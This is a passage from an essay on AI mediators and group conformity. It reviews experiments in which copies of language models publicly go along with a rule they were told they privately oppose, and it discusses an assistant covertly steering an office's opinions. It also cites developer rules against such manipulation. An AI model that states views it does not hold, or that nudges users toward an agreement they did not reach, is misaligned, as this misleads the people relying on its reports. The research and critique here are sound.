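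Asking people privately and reporting back is close to what some AI mediators already do. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested one called the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it.

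People preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the revised statements won more approval than the first drafts and that the groups ended up less divided. The first drafts gave majority and minority opinions roughly their due weight, but the revised statements tended to give minority opinions too much.

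A mediator like this could reveal that everyone in an office dislikes the late evenings, because each person writes to the system before seeing a group statement. But Tessler and his colleagues tested it on people who disagreed about public questions and had little to fear from one another. The reduced division also shows that some participants changed their minds, and creating agreement is different from uncovering it. If the office assistant drafted a persuasive statement in favor of leaving at six, the workers' approval would not show what they had wanted before, so the assistant should record their opinions first.

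Later experiments have begun to look at what people think before they talk. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants reflected on a policy with an AI system, reflected without one, or watched an irrelevant video, and then discussed the policy in groups of three. The researchers put a supporter and an opponent in each group, which makes sense for studying disagreement but excludes groups whose members all privately agree. A test for Maria's office would need groups whose members share a private opinion and have some reason to hide it.

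*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read and reply. When a norm is unpopular, this brings back the original problem. A representative that had learned Maria's preferences from the hours she works would argue for staying late, and the twenty-nine other representatives would agree.

### Groups of language models

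A company might also ask several copies of a language model to advise on a decision or to simulate how its staff would react. Such groups can themselves publicly agree on an answer that contradicts the ones their members give privately.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) gave twenty copies of a model a proposed rule to discuss, such as a return to the office five days a week. YS told sixteen of the copies that they privately opposed the rule and four that they supported it. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, 64 to 94 percent of the opponents' statements were neutral or supportive. When asked privately afterwards what share of the others opposed the rule, the copies underestimated it by 14 to 38 percentage points.

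These figures are less striking than they look. The agents had only the opinions that YS assigned them, and the instructions also described the rule as popular and told opponents to try to fit in. Without those two parts of the instructions, conformity was still between 52 and 92 percent. But YS scored statements by keywords and counted neutral ones as conformity. Some of the assigned opinions were also mild. In a scenario about banning gas leaf blowers, opponents thought the goal was understandable but the timetable was too fast, so an agent could say something favorable without hiding anything.

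In the more informative tests, one agent tried to break the silence by speaking against the rule in one of three ways. YS counted how often open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points.

| What the dissenter said | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have concerns; am I the only one? | 48% | 9% | 14% | 0% |
| Several people have told me they share my concerns | 64% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
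| An anonymous poll found that 80% of us oppose this | 25% | 36% | 8% | 0% |

The exact figure worked less well than the vague hint in the two models that responded most. YS suggests that the agents respond more to social signals than to statistics. They may also have had little reason to believe a poll that none of them remembered taking. Either way, a company shouldn't use such a simulation to predict how its staff would react to a published total, since human groups have sometimes changed quickly after seeing such a figure.

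The Phantom Consensus experiments avoid one of these problems, because the models in them reached their own private decisions. Sheshanarayana and colleagues also tested whether any comments at all, even neutral ones, would make the models less accurate. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 78 percent of the time alone, 75 percent after neutral comments, 66 percent after explicit recommendations from peers and 61 percent after comments that hinted at what the group favored. After the hints, it was wrong 77 percent of the time about what most of the other copies had privately decided.

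Showing the copies one another's private decisions corrected most of these errors, but not in every model. Llama 3.1 8B was right 73 percent of the time when answering alone, 60 percent after the hints and 56 percent after seeing the private decisions. A company that consults several copies should therefore record each copy's answer before it sees the others', and keep those answers instead of relying on a final discussion.

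### What developers ask of their assistants

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, tell models not to steer users toward an agenda of their own, whether by manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. They also tell models that act on a user's behalf to stay within a scope the user has agreed to. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to protect people's ability to reason and reach their own conclusions. It treats influence that a model would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

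Both documents count against secretly nudging an office out of its habits, but they are less clear about whether an assistant should offer to help. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should respect existing institutions and ways of life, and also help people reflect in ways they would endorse. In Maria's office, respect could mean leaving the evenings alone, while helping people reflect could mean asking about them. Edelman and colleagues criticize written principles of this kind, including the Model Spec, for not explaining how their values relate to one another. For example, it is unclear whether a principle of respect for autonomy protects Maria's decision to stay tonight or her chance to choose different hours with the others.

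Suppose Maria asks the assistant whether anyone else would like to go home at six. It shouldn't repeat what Tom told it in confidence, or guess from the times people log off at home. It could say that it can't speak for her colleagues, but offer to survey them all anonymously if she and the manager agree. If the manager refuses, the assistant can still tell her that a full office at seven is poor evidence that everyone wants to be there.
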